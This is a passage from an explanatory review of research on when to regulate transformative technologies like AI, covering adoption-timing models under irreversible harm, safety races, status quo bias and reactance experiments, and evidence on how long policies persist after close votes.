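With these numbers, waiting is better only if removal is impossible and the harm would become known over time without anyone using the technology. Forty years ago, Fisher and Hanemann distinguished learning that requires going ahead with a project from learning that does not, and said that which kind applies is an empirical question. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to learn whether there is oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second kind of learning was often more relevant to environmental decisions. Economists who write about AI now disagree over which kind applies to it.

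In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, time alone brings the answer. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may at some point cause a disaster, after which it does continuing damage wherever it is in use, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, it should adopt the new one once

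$$\underbrace{Q_N - Q_O}_{\text{gain now}} \;>\; \underbrace{\mu\lambda}_{\substack{\text{yearly risk}\\ \text{of disaster}}} \times \underbrace{\eta}_{\substack{\text{chance of}\\ \text{being stuck}}} \times \underbrace{\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta - 1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]}_{\text{loss if stuck}}.$$

Here $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the sector's output with the new and old technology, $g_N$ and $g_O$ are their growth rates, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $\delta$ is the damage as a multiple of output. If every sector could switch back, $\eta$ would be zero and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better, so all of the delay comes from irreversibility. In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors would be unable to switch back, but they cite no evidence for that figure.

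The example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, which falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, the present value of the damage to a sector that is stuck with the technology is about 71 times one year's net damage if growth is 2.6%, and 500 times if it is 3.8%. Much of the longer delay therefore results from the 3.8% growth rate being so close to the discount rate. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth means adoption should be faster.

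Acemoglu and Lensman say there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about such values. They got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. The model more clearly supports the view that firms adopt too early, since this requires only that they bear less than the full damage. Where taxes tailored to each sector are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

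*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people learn whether AI is harmful by using it. If it is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the share of the market that has adopted it. With the numbers from the two-period example and free removal, full deployment is worth $20 - 70\mu$, where $\mu$ is the chance of harm. The regulator should therefore deploy if $\mu$ is below about 29%, compared with 17% if there were no learning.

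If a technology cannot be removed once deployed, learning through use makes an optimistic regulator more careful and a pessimistic one bolder. At a 10% chance of harm, a regulator that cannot learn would deploy the technology everywhere, while one that learns through use should stop at 90% of the market in the first period. At an 18% chance, the regulator that cannot learn would not deploy it at all, while the one that learns should deploy it to about 46% of the market.

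These results depend on how much use it takes to reveal a harm, a point Fisher and Hanemann also raised. If a trial in 5% of the market were enough to reveal the harm, the trial would be worth 8.95 in the irreversible case, compared with 8 for deploying everywhere. That would favour a policy like the one Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator would choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, and after a trial it would either release the system or withdraw it.

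Gans thinks testing before release works for drugs and building materials but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still do damage once everyone uses it. Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman estimate how much regulators would learn about AI from waiting a year or from running a trial of a given size.

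### Speed limits and safety research

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning and look for a policy that works well whichever one matters more. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as information comes in. The firm in their model is keener on the technology than society is. If the firm chooses to stay below the cap, society has no reason to want it to go faster, so the regulator needs no additional taxes or subsidies. They also prove that, among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, this is the only one that the regulator would never later want to replace. But the proof concerns only what the regulator wants, and the model leaves out lobbying to remove the cap.

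The model also assumes that a firm can never scale a technology back down. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, defends a similar assumption about research by noting that people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how. That argument is more convincing for knowledge than for use, because a country can close its nuclear reactors while its physicists still know how to build them.

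Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature. They write that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. This outcome is weak evidence about whether going ahead was wise, because in the two-period example deployment turns out well nine times in ten, even in the case where the regulator should have waited.

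Delay can also be useful because researchers can use the time to make the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its growing computing power among customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, since a rival could catch up during a longer delay.

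In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would, without protection, be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed rate of progress, this would take at least 17 of the company's 30 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could both keep the danger under the ceiling and meet the 30-month deadline.

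One policy that can keep them is to do safety research first. The company then follows its original development path, which takes a smaller share of its computing power because the total has grown. After a year's delay, work that would have taken half of the total at the start takes one eighth. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan took the 75% and other inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

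### Short and long races

Gan's model includes the rival only as a deadline, while *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race itself. Teams compete for a large prize and earn small payoffs along the way. A team that skips safety work moves $s$ times as fast but has a chance $p$ of a setback that wipes out its gains.

In a short race, the prize matters much more than the earnings along the way. If every team is careless, the teams reach the prize $s$ times as fast but keep it with probability $1 - p$. Being careful is therefore better for the group only if $s(1-p) < 1$, that is, if $p > 1 - 1/s$.

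Each team's own incentives are different. Leaving speed and setbacks aside, a careless team wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, while a careful team wins half against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. Carelessness has a three-to-one advantage, so it spreads unless $3s(1-p) < 1$, or equivalently $p > 1 - 1/(3s)$.

If careless teams move 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the teams gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks, so regulation would leave them worse off. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though the teams would be better off if everyone were careful, so regulation helps. Above 78%, the teams are careful without regulation.

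In a long race, steady earnings matter more than the distant prize. Careful teams then usually do best without regulation, and under some conditions Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking. The case for a rule therefore depends on how close the prize is, which is separate from how much society already depends on the technology. Han and colleagues used theory partly because data on the race are hard to get.

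Welfare in the model is the average payoff of the teams. The boundaries are the same when the teams share the loss from a setback, but a disaster could also hurt people outside the race. Counting those people would lower the first boundary and leave the second where it is, so regulation would help in more cases.

### When delay multiplies the harm

One argument for acting early, even when little is known, comes from complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that if a risk spreads exponentially through connected systems, the costs of delay are "often multiplicative", while those of early action are "often linear and additive". A harm that doubles every month, for example, is 32 times as large after five months, whereas five months of precautions cost five times as much as one month.

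The article uses a pandemic as its model for this. Closing a border does the most good before the disease has crossed it and may do little afterwards. The case for intervention can therefore weaken as evidence accumulates. A late constraint on this kind of harm might be useless even if a legislature were willing to pass it.

Whether AI harms behave like this depends on whether they spread by themselves. If twice as many employers use a biased hiring tool, it does roughly twice as much harm, so delay adds to the harm without multiplying it. But a fault in a system that controls part of the power grid might spread to other networks. The article treats the degree of interconnection as a central consideration and leaves its study in particular settings to future work. It does not measure how fast the harm from delay grows for AI.

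Benefits can also compound. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, suggests that a richer society with better AI may be more able to prevent catastrophes, in which case slowing growth could increase the danger.

### When growth weakens the regulator

All these models treat the difficulty of reversal as given. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that reversal gets harder as the industry grows. Like Gans, he assumes that people learn about a technology's harms mostly by using it, so the regulator may find out what to do only after the industry has become strong enough to stop the regulator from acting.

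Callander makes the argument verbally, but the two-period example gives some idea of its strength. Suppose that removal is technically free and that the industry blocks it with probability $q$. Deploying is then worth $13 - 5q$. If the harm becomes known over time even without deployment, waiting is worth 9, so the regulator should wait only if $q$ is above 80%. If the damage is 90 per period instead of 60, deploying is worth $10 - 8q$, and the threshold falls to 12.5%. Moderately larger damage can therefore turn political entrenchment from a minor concern into a decisive one. But if the harm becomes known only through use, deploying is better at both damage levels, even when the industry is certain to block removal.

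Callander wants to stop the industry's economic power from turning into political power, but he doesn't conclude that governments should hold the industry back. Legislatures could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong, or separate the firms with the most money from those with the most jobs and public appeal. He also warns that the first successful firms may lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach. Later entrants would then copy that approach to avoid a political fight, and better ones would go unexplored.

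Winter and Bullock also want governments to prepare without imposing detailed rules yet. They recommend hiring experts, setting up secure testing and creating flexible legal powers now, because this takes years. If such preparation made an irreversible deployment freely reversible, the value of the regulator's best choice in the original example would rise from 9 to 13 when time reveals the harm, and from 8 to 13 when only use reveals it. The preparation would be worth less if the industry could stop a well-prepared agency from using its powers.

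## Experiments and surveys on status quo bias, new technology and new rules

Economic models of regulation mostly take people's preferences as given, but experiments suggest that preferences depend partly on what people already have. If so, a rule restricting a technology could be harder to pass after people have adopted it than before, even if the technology had no lobby and cost nothing to replace. But this status quo bias can also protect familiar rules.

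### The original experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them in their first year of business school, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one task, the students divided a road safety commission's budget between research on safer cars and research on safer highways. One version listed four splits without mentioning a current one. In the other versions, one of the four was already in use, and students could keep it or switch. The options were the same in every version, so students who cared only about the budget should have made the same choices in each.

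Students were more likely to choose a policy when it was described as the current one. When the questionnaire didn't say how the money was currently split, 18% chose to spend 70% on cars and 30% on highways. When this was already a commission's existing policy, 52% chose it, and when the commission had a different policy, 16% did. These percentages come from groups of only 28, 48 and 80 students respectively, but most of the other tasks produced a similar pattern. Of the 24 options in the four-option tasks, 17 were most popular when they were the status quo, less popular when no status quo was given, and least popular when another option was the status quo.

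Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled their data to estimate the size of the effect. If a share $N$ of people would choose an option in the neutral version, then roughly

$$\text{share as the status quo} = 0.17 + 0.83N, \qquad \text{share as an alternative} = 0.83N.$$

In a choice between two options, an alternative therefore wins a majority only if its $N$ is above about 60%, while the status quo wins if its $N$ is above about 40%. Suppose voters behaved like these students, and 55% of them would favour a limit on a technology if neither the limit nor unrestricted use were the status quo. The limit would get about 46% of the vote if the technology was unrestricted, and about 63% if the limit was already in force. Samuelson and Zeckhauser make a similar calculation for an incumbent politician, but they call it a metaphor and do not claim to explain real elections.

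The bias also affected the prices students named. In one task they imagined running a consulting firm from either an older office or a newer, more convenient one, with the new landlord paying for any move. Students who started in the older office would pay extra for the newer one, on average about 10% of the new rent. Students who started in the newer office wanted a rent cut of about 22% to leave it. These students had only read about the office, so the price users would accept to give up a product may overstate how much they depend on it.

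Another task resembles adopting a technology before its harm appears. Students leased aircraft for an airline and could change the lease a year later at no cost. Of those who began with a good economic forecast, half leased a large fleet and kept it after the forecast turned bad. In all, 57% of this group chose the large fleet under the bad forecast, compared with 43% of students who got the bad forecast first. Only 51 students took this version of the task, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

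People can show a lot of inertia in real decisions too. In the 1980s, members of a large US pension scheme for academics could change how their contributions were split between two funds. They could do this every year for free, but only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so. But inertia is not always bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that new members chose much the same splits as long-standing members of the same age, so many members may have had no reason to change.

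### Why people keep what they have

Keeping the status quo can be rational if switching is costly. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude this explanation by describing decisions in which switching cost little or nothing. Another possible explanation is loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. People who compare an alternative with what they have now count its drawbacks as losses and its advantages as gains, so an alternative that is equally good overall looks worse. But the bias also appeared in the budget task and others that did not describe the options as gains and losses, so loss aversion is probably not the whole explanation.

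People may also treat an option's existence as evidence that it is good. A student who reads that the commission spends 70% of its budget on cars may assume that somebody had a reason for this. Samuelson and Zeckhauser accept that this could explain some of the results in the budget task, where students had almost no other information. Regret may also contribute to the bias. People tend to blame themselves more for a bad result caused by acting than for one caused by doing nothing, which could make a legislator reluctant to change a law that seems to work.

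The explanation for status quo bias matters for regulation. Switching costs are real, and a legislature should count them. If voters assume a product is safe because officials haven't acted against it, evidence of harm can correct them. Evidence may do less against loss aversion, since voters who know all the facts will still dislike losing the product.

A replication helps somewhat in choosing between the explanations. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original tasks online. First, 311 US participants did two of the tasks, and a year later another 316 did all four. The researchers published their plans in advance and checked that participants understood each task. They calculated that the original study had too few students to measure the effects precisely.

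The bias appeared again in the budget task and, less strongly, in tasks about job offers and investments. In the budget task, the odds of choosing an option were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the status quo as when another option was. But Xiao and colleagues found little or no bias in a task about the colour of a new car, in which a dealer has set aside a car in one colour and the buyer then learns that three other colours are available. The buyer can switch just by telling the dealer, and there is no reason to think the first colour is better.

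The car task therefore comes closest to testing a preference for the status quo for its own sake, and it gave the weakest result. In the other tasks, participants may have stuck with the status quo partly because they imagined drawbacks to switching or took the status quo as a sign of quality. Xiao and colleagues suggest, for example, that people may have thought about the trouble of moving house for a new job. If this is right, voters' attachment to an established technology may be more reasonable and more open to evidence than the word "bias" implies.

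### How much of the effect survives correction

Researchers have studied defaults far more often than the original questionnaire tasks. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan. It resembles existing law, which stays in force if the legislature does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in studies with a yes-or-no choice.

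The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite. Defaults had more influence on consumer choices than on environmental ones. Their influence was also stronger when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo, which again suggests that inference contributes to the effect.

Journals may prefer striking results, which would make the average too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Adding estimates for the missing studies would raise the average to 0.80, though they advise caution because the studies differ so much. However, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a large collection of experiments on nudges, the wider group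 of techniques that steer people without restricting their options. The adjustment reduced the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, the effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43.

Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) applied a different correction to the same collection in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* They estimated the true average at about 0.17, compared with 0.53 in the published results they analysed. A reviewer quoted in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect* (Chambers, 2023) objects that criticism of nudges in general does not automatically apply to defaults, which are among the strongest nudges. So default effects are probably real, but 0.68 may well be too high.

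A smaller status quo bias would narrow the gap between the support a limit needs to pass and the support it needs to survive. If the bias were a third of the size that Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated, for example, a limit would need about 53% support to pass and 47% to survive, instead of 60% and 40%, and the bias would decide only fairly close votes.

### Technologies older than the people who judge them

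The earlier experiments on status quo bias concern budgets, jobs and pensions. In *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, Smiley and Fisher (2022) looked for a similar bias in attitudes to technology, in four studies of 2,454 US adults. In one study, participants read about aerogel, a very light, porous material that few of them knew. The questionnaire gave each person a false date for its invention, either 15 years before their birth or 15 years after. Participants rated aerogel's impact on society from −3 to 3, and gave higher ratings when the invention supposedly came before their birth.

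Participants were randomly assigned a date, so differences between old and young people cannot explain the result. They also had no reason to depend on aerogel, which suggests that a technology's age can make it more acceptable even without revenue or habit. But the two dates were 30 years apart, and people who thought aerogel was 40 years old, rather than 10, may have assumed that any dangers would already have come to light. The experiment does not show whether people care about a technology's date relative to their own birth or just trust older technologies more.

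The other three studies used real technologies. Participants' age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. They thought better of technologies invented before their earliest memories, and judged a technology's effect on society significantly more negatively if they could remember life without it. The pattern also varied with how much a person relied on the status quo in other decisions. In the Nautilus interview *Why are people biased against new technology?* (2022), Fisher said that people assume a technology from before their birth is "a part of how the world works".

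However, real technologies differ in more than age. Those that have survived for decades may be safer or more useful than those that have not, and people may know more about them. All four studies recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Its users are probably more comfortable with technology than most voters. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, points out that participants in online studies like the aerogel one could look up the real date.

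Personal experience also seems to matter among people living at the same time. In December 2019, researchers gave 1,500 US adults a list of technologies and social changes, such as television, heavy metal and social media. The participants marked the ones they had grown up with and the ones they thought were corrupting the young. They were about 56% more likely to call something corrupting if they had not grown up with it, a gap of about 9 percentage points. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers allowed for differences between the items. In the questionnaire, the researchers also told participants that children appeared to be in decline and asked only for the causes, which probably encouraged them to look for something to blame.

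These findings only loosely support the claim about timing. A technology can gain a billion users in a few years, but it takes about 18 years for anyone born after its invention to reach voting age. Until then, most voters remember life without it and may judge it harshly. On this evidence, status quo bias could continue to help advocates of restriction for years after people come to depend on a technology.

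But Smiley and Fisher asked participants how they thought a technology affected society, not whether they would give it up. Someone may believe that smartphones have harmed society and still refuse to give theirs up. Dependence concerns people's willingness to give up a technology, so a technology may be both unpopular and hard to restrict.

### How people react to a rule before it is certain

People may react to a new restriction by resisting it and valuing the threatened freedom more, which is called reactance. They may instead rationalize the restriction, persuading themselves that it is good or that the freedom never mattered much. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the reaction depends on whether people think the restriction is certain.

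In one experiment, researchers told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group learned nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect only if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more, and those who thought it was merely likely liked them less. Only students who drove often showed these effects.

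The evidence from this study is fairly weak. Each group had about 25 students, and the results for the whole sample were near the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.04$ for the certain law and $0.06$ for the uncertain one). The students might also have taken a certain law as a sign that everybody agreed with it, and a coming vote as a sign that some people did not.

Laurin and colleagues designed their other study to exclude that possibility. They told 258 US adults about a plan to ban using mobile phones while driving, either in the United States or in India. Both versions described the same level of agreement, but only the US ban would affect the participants. When the US ban was certain, participants cared less about using a phone while driving than those who read about the same plan in India. When it was uncertain, they cared more, and it made no difference whether the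 chance of defeat was described as quite small or reasonable.

If this holds outside the laboratory, opposition should be strongest while a legislature is still debating a rule, because people know the rule can still fail. Laurin and colleagues also count a rule as uncertain if officials struggle to enforce it or its opponents may get it repealed. A company that openly breaks a rule and asks its users to fight it, as ride-hailing companies did, may therefore prolong reactance even after the rule has passed. But Laurin and colleagues expect that people would refuse to rationalize some restrictions, even certain ones, because the restrictions are too sudden or too abhorrent. A ban on something people use for hours every day might be one of these.

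### Attitudes after a rule takes effect

Laurin followed this with three field studies, published in 2018 as *Inaugurating Rationalization*. They covered a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain places in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people rationalized the new state of affairs more in the days just after it began than in the days just before. They already knew it was coming and had little time to learn about its effects, so the increase seems to have come from its taking effect rather than from evidence that it worked.

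Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm studied a wider range of rules over longer periods. They used survey data on 49,674 people and ran six preregistered experiments with 4,629 participants. According to *Why people reject new rules* (2025), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, the surveys covered workplace smoking bans in several European countries, seatbelt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands. Reactance was much stronger before the rules took effect than afterwards.

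Surveys like these cannot easily separate the effect of a rule from other changes. Attitudes to smoking, for instance, may already have been hardening, and governments may have acted for that reason. People may also have changed their minds because they saw that restaurants stayed open or that the air was cleaner. Surveys taken long after a rule began also leave out rules that governments dropped because opposition did not fade.

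In experiments in Britain and Germany, participants gave their views on measures such as a vaccine mandate, a speed limit and new taxes on alcohol and meat. Half read that the measure was about to take effect, and half read that it had been in force for a year. The second group showed less reactance, whatever they thought of the issue. They may have inferred that a rule in force for a year had caused no disaster. Participants also only imagined the rules, and people living under them might react differently.

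Granulo and his colleagues attribute the difference to attention. Before a rule takes effect, people think mainly about what they will lose, such as a habit or a convenience. Once it is in force, they think more about what society gains. In one experiment, participants who read about the benefits to society in advance were much less inclined to reject the measure. This suggests that advocates of late constraints can reduce opposition before a vote, as well as wait for it to fade afterwards.

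Most people in Stockholm opposed a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the busy centre, before the city began a seven-month trial in January 2006. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth. In a referendum that September, a narrow majority of the city's voters supported the charge, and it became permanent in 2007. Support later rose to around two thirds. Residents had seen the charge work, so learning may explain as much of the change in opinion as status quo bias does.

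Support for congestion charges has also risen in other cities after charging began, though not always enough to win a vote. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013, and attitudes to it improved, but a majority still voted against it in an advisory referendum the next year. Politicians kept the charge anyway. In New York, Siena polls found more city voters against the charge than for it shortly before it began in January 2025, but a few months later more wanted to keep it than to end it. By then the Trump administration was trying to stop the charge, so some voters in a mostly Democratic city may have changed their minds for partisan reasons.

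### How the bias changes sides

When a technology is new, people are used to life without it, but the law usually already allows it. A limit would keep daily life as it is but change the law, so status quo bias could lead people to support or oppose the limit. None of these experiments tests whether keeping daily life the same matters more to people than keeping the law the same.

| Stage | What people are used to | What the law says | What the bias favours |
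|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is new | Life without it | Usually allows it | Unclear |
| People use it every day | Life with it | Allows it | The technology |
| A limit has been in force for some time | Life under the limit | Restricts it | The limit |

Status quo bias therefore predicts that a late constraint will meet opposition when it is proposed, but that the opposition will often fade if it passes. This may partly explain why industrial democracies have managed, as Parson observed, to restrict so many established technologies. The same tendency would also protect an unwise limit, because people get used to bad rules as well as good ones.

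It is harder to say how high the hurdle is for regulating a technology that people depend on heavily. Few of the studies involve giving up a product that people use every day. Smoking bans come closest, since many smokers are addicted, but they banned smoking only in certain places and left cigarettes on sale. Speed limits and congestion charges let people keep their cars. The results are therefore better evidence about limits on how people use a technology than about bans on the technology itself.

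Most of the studies also measure attitudes, which affect legislation only through elections, referendums and politicians' expectations. A politician who expects opposition to fade still has to get through the months before it does, when a mobilised minority can do more political damage than a poll suggests. Stockholm's politicians eased this problem by introducing the congestion charge as a trial before holding the referendum. Laurin's theory suggests that a temporary rule should provoke more reactance than a permanent one, because people can still hope to defeat it. Support in Stockholm still grew, perhaps because drivers saw the emptier roads before they voted.

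## Close votes and lobbying records: how long policies last and why

Attitudes are only indirect evidence of whether a rule will last. In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff used historical records to examine directly whether a vote affects which policies are in force decades later. Freitas-Groff gave the example of Oregon, which had an income tax in 2023 while neighbouring Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier.

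### Comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats

Simply comparing proposals that passed with proposals that failed would show little about the effect of passage, because popular proposals are more likely to pass and probably also more likely to survive. They might be in force decades later even if they had lost the original vote.

Regression discontinuity avoids this problem. Suppose one ballot measure gets 50.1% of the vote and another gets 49.9%. Rain on polling day could have reversed either result, so the two measures probably had similar support, but only one became law. If narrow winners are much more likely than narrow losers to be in force 40 years later, the likely reason is that they passed.

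In symbols, let $m$ be the margin of victory, which is negative for a defeat, and let $P_t(m)$ be the share of measures with that margin that are in force after $t$ years. The effect of passing is the jump at zero:

$$E_t = \lim_{m \downarrow 0} P_t(m) \;-\; \lim_{m \uparrow 0} P_t(m).$$

The method fails if someone can control the outcome of a close vote. This is a bigger worry in a legislature, where party leaders count votes in advance, than in a referendum with thousands of voters.

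### Effects that last a century

Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Passing made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later. At 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

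If all the winners and none of the losers took effect at first, the gap between them began at 100 points and shrank by about 60 over the century. About 20 of those points come from winners that disappeared, and the other 40 from losers that passed later, many of them within a few years or decades. A policy that narrowly passes is therefore fairly likely to last. Most policies that narrowly fail never pass, though they have a substantial chance of doing so.

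Freitas-Groff rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and also looked at official forecasts of how it would change public finances. Neither measure predicted how long the effect lasted, which is evidence against the explanation that these are trivial laws nobody bothers to repeal. The results were similar across topics and political leanings. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums, which cover shorter periods, showed a similar pattern.

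He estimates that passing a policy keeps it in force for at least 100 additional years on average. This figure is less certain than the others. If passage raises the chance that a policy is in force by an average of 50 percentage points over the first century, only 50 of the extra years fall within that century, and the rest are extrapolated. Only votes from before the mid-1920s have a 100-year record.

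Freitas-Groff also treats a policy as surviving if some version of it remains in force. A limit that lawmakers later weakened could still count, so his results are better evidence that rules survive than that they stay strict.

### Falling attention

Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that people stop paying attention. An issue tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then drifts back towards its normal level. Few people then work to repeal a policy that passed or to revive one that failed, so the result of the vote stands.

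The timing of the changes fits this explanation. Suppose the effect falls from 100 points to 50 in the first 20 years. If people kept returning to the issue at the same rate, the effect would halve every 20 years and be only about 3 points after a century. It is actually over 40, so most reversals must happen early. But the same pattern would appear if voters kept fighting over some issues and had never cared much about the others.

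Better evidence comes from comparing issues. If policies last because attention falls, they should be less durable where attention stays high. Freitas-Groff found that passing a measure had a less persistent effect when the measure had more news coverage before the election season or directly affected more people. The difference was not dramatic, but it suggests that the average ballot measure may be a poor guide to how long limits on a widely used technology would last.

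Dependence could produce the same overall record, because a limit that passes would stop people from coming to depend on the technology, and one that fails would let them. If dependence explains the record, advocates should act before a technology spreads, but if attention explains it, they should act while people care about the issue, which might be when the technology is new or decades later, after an accident.

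The evidence favours attention over growing support as the explanation for why policies last. Freitas-Groff found no sign that passing a policy changes voters' opinions of it or builds support over time. But Coate and Morris's theory predicts such support, because firms defend the rules they have invested under. The surveys of smoking bans and speed limits also suggested that people come to accept a rule once they live with it, though perhaps mainly when they notice the rule every day.

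The dependence explanation may still hold for some kinds of policy. Many ballot measures, such as changes to voting procedures, give firms no reason to build anything, so averaging across all measures could hide an effect specific to industrial regulation. Freitas-Groff says he has too few cases to tell whether particular areas, such as pollution regulation, differ from the rest.

In at least one case, a policy may have created its own defenders. Under President Obama, the US Justice Department enforced federal cannabis law laxly, and the Trump administration did not depart from this approach, despite supposedly opposing it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* cites this as an example of a president's decision surviving because it changed which groups had power.

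The effect of passing is also weaker where politicians can bargain over the details. Proposals that fail in Congress often pass later in a diluted form, and Freitas-Groff found a similar result for taxes. Legislatures can bargain over many limits on technology too, by raising a threshold or adding an exemption.

Passing a proposal may have a smaller long-term effect when it wins comfortably. In a simulation added to a later version of the paper, the effect after 100 years was about 25% smaller for proposals with more than 55% support, because more of them would have passed eventually anyway. An early constraint that passes easily could therefore last a long time and still make less difference than one that passes narrowly.

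### Trying again after a defeat

Advocates who lose narrowly often try again soon. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied 1,640 referendums on preserving open land in 1,031 US municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Over the next five years, municipalities that narrowly rejected a measure held on average 0.47 more referendums than those that narrowly approved one, and passed 0.28 more. Most of the additional votes were held within a year. Second attempts succeeded about half the time.

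Despite these later successes, places that had initially voted no never caught up in funding, on average, with places that had voted yes. Voters seemed to respond well to revised proposals, but Gill and colleagues found no sign that advocates who had narrowly lost made systematic revisions.

A second chance is probably less useful for restricting a technology than for protecting land. Developers may build on some of the land between votes, but most of it will still be there. A technology can go from a few thousand users to many millions in five years, so a restriction that narrowly fails early on may not be reconsidered until many people depend on the technology.

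The 40-point figure measures the effect of tipping a vote when the losing side may try again, so it understates the effect of a successful campaign on an issue that nobody else would take up. Adjusting for later attempts raises the estimate to about 60 points, but this relies on the strong assumption that passing a policy has the same effect on the first attempt as on later ones. Freitas-Groff concludes that the people who propose policies are "very much in the driver's seat".

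### What happens to lobbying campaigns

Referendums are unusual, and the best evidence on ordinary lawmaking comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), in which Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in US federal politics for four years each. To avoid studying only famous disputes, they sampled organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active ones the highest chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation about the most recent issue he or she had worked on. The answers ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes.

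After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it was still unchanged on 58, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. In a review of the book, Yackee (2010) asks whether change on 40% of issues in four years shows a bias towards the status quo or that change is frequent. We can't tell from the count alone, because nobody knows how many of the proposals deserved to pass.

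Policy changed on 30 of the 98 issues (31%) in the first two years, but on only 10 of the remaining 68 (15%) in the next two. Change may have slowed because attention fell, since lobbyists had named issues that were active at the time, or because the easiest changes came first.

Baumgartner and colleagues grouped the participants on each issue into sides according to the result they wanted, and estimated each side's chance of success within two years. They compared sides that differed in resources, such as money, lobbyists and members, and in their relations with the president's administration.

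| Situation | Defenders keep the existing policy | Challengers get at least a modest change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Few resources compared with opponents (20th percentile) | 76% | 17% |
| Many resources compared with opponents (80th percentile) | 94% | 32% |
| Administration not on the other side | 88% | 24% |
| Administration on the other side | 29% | 6% |

The first two rows give a rough idea of how much an industry's growth might matter. If growth took the defenders of a permissive policy from the 20th percentile to the 80th, their chance of losing would fall from 24% to 6%. But the estimates compare different issues, not the same issue before and after an industry grew, and the advantage had weakened by the fourth year. The president's position made a larger difference, though presidents may avoid fights they expect to lose.

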